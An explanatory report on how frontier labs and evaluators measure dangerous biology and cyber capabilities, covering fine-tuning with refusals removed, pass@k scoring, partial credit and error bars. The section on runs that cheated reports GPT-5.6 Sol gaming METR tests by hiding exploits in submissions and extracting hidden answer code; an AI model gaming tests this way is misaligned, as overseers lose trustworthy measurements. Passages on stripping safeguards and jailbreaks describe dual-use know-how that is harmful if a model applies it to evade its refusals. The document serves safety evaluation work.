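For biology, the team removed the model's refusals and trained it to answer questions with a web browser. The training material included public biology tests, expert data, and laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and gave it a terminal and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

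The biology training raised scores substantially on many tests. But the retrained model beat a helpful-only o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. It also remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model, with browsing.

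The cyber training barely improved gpt-oss. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions didn't help either. The model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act on its own, so further hacking practice added little.

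The team attributes most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to the browser. If that holds for other models, a tester with a helpful-only version and good tools would get much of the same gain without an expensive training run. But the result comes from one model, gpt-oss, and probably depends on how thoroughly its developer had already trained it.

OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, so a retrained gpt-oss that was no better than o3 should also be below High. This reasoning depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. The results contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss, but the team admitted that it might not have reached the model's full ability, because its training sets were small, its scaffolds were simple, and it had not tried restoring the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data.

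Another argument for release was that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The team had fine-tuned gpt-oss but not those models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Still, developers can't rely on this argument indefinitely because, as Wallace and colleagues warn, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could together bring open-weight models to High or Critical capability.

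### Newer tests of open-weight models

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were close to those of the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". This shows how easily the models' refusals can be removed, but not how much further a determined group could improve the models at biology, which is where OpenAI spent most of its effort.

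*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites recent research in which testers adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse, and calls such testing a necessary step before release. Developers' practice falls well short of such proposals. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

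### Does a closed model need the same test?

The argument against fine-tuning a closed model for a threshold evaluation is that its users can't do the same. As CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, users can't modify the weights of a closed model such as Claude, and the company can monitor and ban them. If testers spend a million dollars training a closed model to hack, the resulting score may reflect an ability that no customer can reach, and it could trigger costly safeguards against a risk that doesn't exist.

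This argument doesn't justify counting refusals as failures, because customers can get round refusals with prompts called *jailbreaks* or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 as a stand-in for what people could get from the closed model in these ways. The argument also fails if the company lets customers fine-tune the model through its own service.

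Testers have good reason to do at least some fine-tuning of closed models too. Customers may find better prompts after release, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can show testers in advance what those prompts might bring out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered after a model is in wide use could show that the model had needed stronger safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning gives testers an advantage over attackers. If testers can't produce a dangerous result even by fine-tuning the model, a customer who can only prompt it is less likely to produce one.

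That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart report that experts believe a determined state could do so. Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's High, also determine how well a company must protect its weights. It would be circular to assume in the test that the weights are safe from theft and then use the result to decide how much protection they need.

A cheap round of supervised fine-tuning therefore seems worthwhile for any model that might be near a threshold. A large reinforcement learning run is harder to justify for a closed model unless theft is a realistic danger or the company may publish the weights later. In August 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new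 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. A test that covered only what those partners could do with prompts would have been out of date once the weights were public.

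## How does the number of attempts change the result?

A language model generates each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same model with the same prompt, tools and token budget can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Testers therefore usually run each task several times and then have to decide how to combine the successes and failures into one score.

This decision makes a large difference on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts inside a fictional company's network of about 20 machines, with no passwords, and must complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Depending on the measure,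 that result gives a score of 30%, 92% or 7%.

### Ways to score repeated attempts

| Measure | What counts as success | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | A single attempt succeeds | Someone who tries once and has to live with the result |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts succeeds | Someone who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked |
| pass^k | All k attempts succeed | Someone who needs the model to work every time |
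| Majority vote | The most common answer is right | Someone who can compare answers but can't check them |
| Best-of-N | The attempt that a person or program picks out of N is right | Someone who can judge which attempt looks best, but may be wrong |

Pass@k applies to an attacker who tries out exploits on his own copy of a program, because he can see whether he has gained control of it. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs an agent to handle the same request properly every time.

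Majority voting works only if answers can match, as numbers or multiple-choice letters do, so it is little use for choosing among ten different computer programs. The best-of-N score depends on the person or system that selects the answer. It equals pass@k for k = N if the selector is perfect, and pass@1 if the selector picks at random.

### Estimating pass@k from a few runs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

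pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. Similarly, pass^k is p multiplied by itself k times.

Testers don't know p, the true success rate. They could use the success rate they observed, which for Mythos Preview would give a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. But *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average. Pass@k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens out, so underestimating p causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true success rate is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83%. Testers who observe 10% will calculate 41%, and testers who observe 50% will calculate 97%. The average of these two estimates is only 69%.

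Chen and colleagues proposed this estimate instead:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts the testers ran, c is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(n, k) is therefore the number of possible groups of k attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups in which every attempt failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups with no success, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share with at least one.

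Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, so n is 10 and c is 3. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts, and 3 of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%.

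The estimate is unbiased, so its errors would average out if the testers repeated the experiment many times, but a single estimate from ten runs can still be far from the truth. For example, the formula gives Mythos Preview a pass@8 of 100% because it failed only seven times, so any group of eight runs has to include a success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that n should be reasonably large compared with k and that the n attempts have to be independent. It also criticizes the practice of running many checks on a single piece of code and entering the number of checks as n, even though the code is only one attempt.

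### Other models on the same attack

A month after the first result, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. It finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had managed 6 and 7. The formulas give these scores:

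| Model | Attempts finished | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 30% | 92% | 7% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 60% | 100% | 33% |
| Best closed model in CAISI's comparison | 7 of 10 | 70% | 100% | 47% |

If a developer's trigger score were 50%, only the last two models would exceed it under pass@1, all four would meet or exceed it under pass@5, and none would reach it under pass^2. With so few runs, a single success can also change the score a lot. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported two successes in ten attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while AISI's May post reported three on the same attack. That extra success raises pass@5 from 78% to 92%.

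The choice of measure makes no difference when a model succeeds in every run or in none. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11. Both models therefore score 100% on every measure in the table, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished and scores zero on all of them.

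AISI had to decide what to count as an attempt. It left out GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. This seems right, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted the run as a failure, pass@1 would have been 92% and pass^2 83%. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so the 100% success rate is for an easier attack than AISI had planned.

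### What an average success rate can hide

Suppose two models each average a 10% success rate on ten tasks. The first succeeds 10% of the time on every task, while the second always succeeds on one task and never on the others. If each model gets ten attempts per task and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the first model's score rises to 65%, because 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. The second model's score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets.

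An attacker with time to spare would prefer the first model, while someone who needs a dependable tool for one particular job might prefer the second. Both models have the same average success rate, so testers need the number of successes on each task to distinguish them. They also have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging, because putting the overall 10% into the formula would give 65% for both models.

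More attempts can change which of two models scores higher. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented example with three tasks. One model has success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on them, and the other has 5%, 10% and 25%. With one attempt per task (pass@1), the first model scores 53% and the second 13%. With 20 attempts, the first scores 67% and the second 84%, because the second is likely to solve each task at least once, while the first will still almost always fail the task with the 0.1% success rate.

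Among real models, too, which one counts as more capable depends partly on whether the test measures what a model can do at least once or what it can do dependably. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi K3 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once (pass@20), at 94%, but it solved only 18% of tasks on all 20 runs (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20.

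### How success grows with more attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in maths and programming tests. They measured *coverage*, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

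They found that this growth often follows a simple curve:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where c is the coverage with k attempts, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. When k is 1, the curve gives exp(a), so a is the logarithm of pass@1. The value of b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster coverage approaches 100%. A curve through DeepSeek's two results has a b of about −0.21 and predicts 27% coverage with five attempts. Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. The fit is worse for some models, notably on formal maths proofs.

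Coverage probably grows slowly because the problems vary widely in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, it would rise quickly and then level off. The model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, and on the thousandth it solves some that it gets right only about once in a thousand tries. Some problems remain unsolved after any realistic number of attempts. The Pythia models, which had little training on code, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

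These gains are available only to someone who can recognize a correct answer. On a set of maths problems, a small Llama model's coverage (the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried to pick one final answer by majority vote, and by best-of-N with a *reward model*, which is a model trained to score answers. Neither method picked the correct answer for more than about two-fifths of the problems, and the larger improvement over the same range of attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

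The models in that study are weak by current standards. In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models do better when a fixed number of tokens is used for one long run or split equally across ten short ones. Using ten short runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but added only 3 to 6 points on the software and advanced maths tests.

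Newer models tended to gain less from splitting a fixed budget into several runs. On the small FrontierMath sample, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Repeated attempts may still help new models, since the comparison also made each attempt shorter. The result suggests that testers with a fixed budget should make runs long enough before adding more of them.

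### Attempts within an attempt

A single run can also contain many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmission added 9 points when the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and 25 points when it was told whether the answer was correct. Two testers could therefore both report pass@1 even if one allowed a single answer and the other hundreds.

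Telling the model whether it has succeeded is realistic for much of hacking, where a working exploit is obvious. It is less realistic for advice about a laboratory procedure, where nobody knows the advice was wrong until the experiment fails, and they may not know even then.

More attempts also give the scoring system more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect answers, and these errors are independent, then the probability of at least one false success in N failed attempts is

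1 − (1 − f)^N

McFadyen and colleagues compared the model that graded Humanity's Last Exam with two stronger ones and found that f, the chance of marking a wrong answer correct, was about 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false success is 0.5% with 10 attempts, 4.9% with 100 and 99% with 10,000. Pass@k with a very large k therefore needs an almost perfect scorer, or someone to check the successes by hand.

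### Successes too rare for the test to find

If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a test of ten runs will show no successes 99% of the time. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts still has a 63% chance of at least one success. Even a model with a 10% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Zero successes in ten runs is decent evidence that a model can't do something reliably, but very weak evidence of what a thousand attempts would produce.

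Testers can't run every task a million times, so they need to forecast rare successes from a smaller sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for models that will receive huge numbers of queries after release. They estimated each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the query will produce the behaviour in question. They found that the highest probability in the sample grows predictably with the number of queries.

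Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a one-in-10,000 chance. Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

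Their method deals with variation between queries, while pass@k deals with repeated attempts at the same task. The method is better suited to a chatbot with millions of users than to a long network attack, where one attempt can use 100 million tokens, so estimating a tiny probability would be expensive.

Testers can also build a second model that produces the rare behaviour more often, so that they can study it in fewer attempts. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of doing this and found that no earlier training method beat simply sampling from the original model until it shows the behaviour, then fine-tuning it on those examples. But this requires finding some examples first, which is hard when the behaviour is very rare.

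Testers also can't use a large k in place of the fine-tuning tests in the previous section. A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that the model can produce solutions that it doesn't produce consistently, and further training might make them more common. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k doesn't predict or set an upper limit on how well the model will do after such training.

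### Which k suits which threat?

A large k makes sense where failed attempts do little harm to the attacker and the attacker can check for success. Someone looking for a flaw in widely used software can install a copy, let the model attack it repeatedly and discard the failures. The main limit is money. AISI describes a measure proposed by Irregular, *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would cost $1,000 per success, a small sum for an exploit that works against an important target. An attacker with $10,000 could afford 1,000 runs, so a test that reported only pass@1 would greatly understate what the attacker could do.

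Reviewing results and recovering from failures can cost more than computing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that cost per success should include this work as well. If an expert has to spend an hour checking whether each attempt worked, a thousand attempts are impractical for almost everyone.

A small k is more realistic where a failed attempt has serious consequences or is likely to be noticed. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. AISI can reset its simulated network before each run. In a real company, a failed attack may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then close the route the next attempt would have used. CAISI notes that The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would raise an alert. Mythos Preview's pass@5 of 92% would therefore be a poor guide to its chances against one closely monitored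 company.

However, a criminal may not care which company he gets into. If he attacks 100 weakly defended networks like the one in the simulation, once each, a pass@1 of 30% means about 30 successful break-ins. He can move on after each failure, and the victims may never share information about the attacks. Even pass@1 therefore indicates a serious threat from this kind of crime.

The choice of measure is harder for biological weapons. A failed laboratory attempt can use up weeks of work and scarce materials, and a beginner may not be able to tell which step went wrong, which is a reason to use pass@1. But asking the model for advice takes almost no time or money, so the same beginner could ask 20 times and follow the most common answer, or have another model choose among the answers. Majority vote and best-of-N therefore seem closer to the beginner's situation than pass@1 or pass@20, provided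 that testers use a selector no better than the one the beginner would have.

The strictest measure, pass^k, suits threats in which a single mistake ruins the operation. If an attack has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success, and no stage can be retried, the whole attack succeeds 35% of the time. But a low pass^k is weak evidence of safety if the attacker can start again, as most of the attackers discussed here can.

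### Choosing k after seeing the results

Ten runs are enough to calculate pass@1, pass@2 and every other value up to pass@10, so testers can look at several threats without doing more runs. But testers who choose the number of attempts after seeing the results can pick the score they prefer. For Mythos Preview's first ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 53%. If the trigger score were 50%, pass@2 would meet it and pass@1 would not, and a developer could make a reasonable case for using either.

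The decision to stop testing can distort the result in the same way. A model with a 10% success rate has a 59% chance of showing no success in 5 runs and a 12% chance of showing none in 20. A developer who hopes to report no successes therefore has a reason to stop early, and may do so innocently because the early runs looked unpromising. Testers can avoid both problems by fixing the number of runs and the value of k in advance and justifying those choices based on the threat.

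The number of attempts also affects comparisons between models. In AISI's results for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview had ten runs with up to 100 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 had five. This biases a comparison of whether each model has ever finished towards Mythos Preview, because a model with a 10% success rate would finish at least once in 41% of sets of five runs and 65% of sets of ten. It doesn't bias a comparison of their average performance, although the average from five runs is less certain.

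Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, and that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. More attempts probably wouldn't change the 59% average much, but they could raise the count of 20 and could not lower it.

The formula for pass@k removes some of this unfairness, because testers can use it to compare models at the same k even if they ran them different numbers of times. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that when StarCoder's developers tested code-writing models, they made 200 attempts per problem with open models and 20 with models they had to reach through a paid service. Both sets of results can give a fair estimate of pass@1, but the estimate from 20 attempts is less precise.

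No formula helps if one figure is for a best run and the other is an average. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released up to February 2026, and the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Its average run matched the best run of any of the seven earlier models, but comparing the two figures directly would suggest no progress.

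## How do partial credit, success criteria and error bars change the result?

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over ten runs. Its score is about 69% with partial credit for each completed step, but 30% if only a finished attack counts. Even with the setup and number of attempts fixed, testers have to choose a scoring rule, decide how to treat broken runs and runs where the model cheated, choose people to compare the model with, and account for chance.

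### Partial credit and full completion

Suppose a test has N tasks, and the model's score on task i is sᵢ, which runs from 0 for no progress to 1 for a finished task. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring new software, gives the two usual ways to combine these scores:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The binary score can't exceed the partial score, because an unfinished task adds nothing to the binary score. On long tasks the gap can be large. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. When the agent stops, the scoring code compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, on average 27 per task.

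| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

If the trigger score were 50%, Opus 4.8 would pass it on partial credit but fall far short on full completion. The scoring rule also affects the ranking, since Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score. It also affects how much the setup appears to matter. When the researchers let Opus 4.7 take several actions per step instead of one, the share of tasks it finished rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score hardly moved. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similarly wide gap between the two scores for Qwen-CUA-Max, which finished 21.2% of tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%.

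Readers can easily mistake one kind of score for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Comparing this with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, which is not a partial score, exaggerates the progress made in a few months. Astra's score also comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work offline, which according to *RSIAgent* are 82 of the 108. The same table gives Claude Opus 5 a partial score of 70.2%, which is a much fairer comparison. OpenAI adds that it tested Claude with the benchmark's official settings, not the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1.

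### When one hard step blocks the harm

The best argument for partial credit is that a model gets a completion score of zero whether it did nothing or failed at the last step. None of the models compared on OSWorld 2.0 finished any of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores on those tasks stayed high. A developer who tracked only completions would get no warning until the first full success, when the model might already be over the threshold.

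Partial credit averages a model's scores across steps, so it can hide the model's frequent failure at a step the attack requires. Suppose an attack has ten necessary steps and the model succeeds 95% of the time on nine of them and 2% of the time on the other. Its average score is about 86%. If nobody can retry a step or help with it, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If someone else can do the hard step for the attacker, the chance rises to 63%. The partial score would then be a better guide than the 1% success rate to the danger from the two people together, but it would be a poor guide to the danger from the attacker alone.

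Developers have used this kind of scoring in tests for biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. A plan can earn most of the points on such a rubric and still contain a mistake that would ruin it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's finding that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

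*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the same question in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but only 4 of its 77 members completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group.

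Hong and colleagues argue that the extra progress matters because people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible, but eight weeks was a fairly long time, and the people with models did not finish more often.

Partial credit therefore seems most useful as an early warning that a harder test is due. For the final decision, testers need to know which steps the model failed and whether the people in question could get past those steps some other way. An average over all the steps is particularly ill-suited to a threshold like OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, because that threshold concerns whether a model removes existing bottlenecks.

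### How reliable does the model have to be?

Testers who count only finished tasks must still choose how often the model has to finish them. METR's time horizons show how much this matters. As METR (2026) explained in March, it fits a curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any reliability p:

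horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same runs on the same tasks. They imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. If a duty began when a model could do an hour's skilled work, Opus 4.5 would trigger it at 50% reliability but fall short by more than half at 80%.

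A 50% average can hide large differences between tasks, as the 10% averages did in the earlier example of two models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also move in opposite directions. METR recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Removing these failures made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the predicted success rate on long tasks. So a model could in principle improve on short tasks and for that reason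 alone fall below a trigger based on the 50% horizon.

Very high reliability is hard to measure. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon wrote in a January 2026 METR post that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero for all of them. If a developer required 99% reliability before a duty applied, few existing tests could therefore trigger it.

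### Runs that cheated

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

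| Treatment of the runs in which Sol cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The Decoder points out that the first figure puts Sol below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Claude Mythos Preview, and the last puts it far above. METR normally counts cheating as failure. It considered none of the three figures robust, partly because its tasks can't give reliable results beyond 16 hours. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

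None of these treatments shows whether Sol could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting a cheated run as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks that the wording of the prompt and the task affects how often a model cheats, so a developer could change the score without changing the model's skill.

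Where time allows, it is better to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this when it corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved detector had found 11 unintended solutions among the model's answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 of the 11 right. The score dropped by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly four times as much. For another BrowseComp result in the same document, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

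How to score a model that cheats on a test also depends on the capability being measured. Reading the answer from hidden files is no evidence of software research ability, but if the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test environment may be better evidence than completing the official task. In that case, a rule that scores every break-in as zero would lower the model's score because it demonstrated the dangerous skill.

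### Broken tasks

A model can fail a task because the task itself is broken. *RSIAgent* compared two systems on OSWorld 2.0 and gave both a zero on one task that had no valid score because its setup failed. With 82 tasks, this lowered each system's score by at most 1.2 percentage points and did not favour either. A threshold evaluation compares one model with a fixed number, so counting broken tasks as zero always makes the model less likely to reach the trigger. If errors make 6 of 50 tasks impossible, a perfect model scores 88% and cannot reach a trigger of 90%.

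Scoring code also sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the code checks only the places along the way, the agent can earn credit for a driving route. METR's scaffold comparison shows the opposite error, a correct answer rejected because of its formatting. The *OSWorld 2.0* researchers looked for both kinds of error by having two people complete each task and by reading the records of several models' attempts.

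Fixing flawed test tasks can change a result substantially. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it removed 15, changed 53 and added 73. Many of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new task set and to chance. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour trigger without any change to the model.

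### Who sets the human standard?

A time horizon depends on human times as much as on the model's successes. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their times on each task. An ordinary average would be about 25% higher, because a few slow people pull it up. If every task's time rose by that much, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would become about 6 hours. METR also leaves out people who gave up, although their failure suggests that the task takes longer than they spent on it. In its January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

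The result of a knowledge test also depends on which human score the developer uses as the trigger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that gets three-quarters of the questions wrong can beat that average, but the same model might be well below the best expert's score. OpenAI's trigger for TroubleshootingBench is between the average and the best, at the 80th percentile of 12 people, so it depends heavily on the scores of two or three of them.

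Recruiting better people makes the model look weaker in both kinds of test. Faster professionals shorten the measured length of each task, and more knowledgeable experts raise the score the model has to reach. Top experts may be the right comparison if the concern is that a model will surpass everyone. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieve without the model, which is the more relevant baseline for a threshold about helping beginners.

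### Which end of the error range counts?

Suppose a model solves 9 of 20 tasks and the trigger score is 50%. The measured rate, p, is 45%, so the model appears to be below the trigger. But 20 tasks are few, and another 20 of the same kind might have given a different result. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that are consistent with the data. For n independent tasks its ends are

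(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.45 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 26% to 66%. The point estimate is below the trigger and the upper bound is well above it.

The developer therefore has to decide which of these numbers to compare with the trigger. The binomial formula shows what the decision does to two models whose true success rates are ten points above and ten points below 50%:

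| Number compared with the 50% trigger | Fewest successes in 20 that reach it | Chance that a 60% model stays below | Chance that a 40% model reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 6 | 0.2% | 87% |
| Point estimate | 10 | 13% | 24% |
| Lower bound | 15 | 87% | 0.2% |

Using the lower bound delays duties until the developer has strong evidence of the capability, and they would usually not apply to the more capable model. Using the upper bound almost always catches that model, but it usually imposes safeguards on the weaker one too. The upper bound seems the natural choice where the possible harm is very large and the safeguards are affordable, because showing that a model is safely below a threshold requires an upper limit on its ability.

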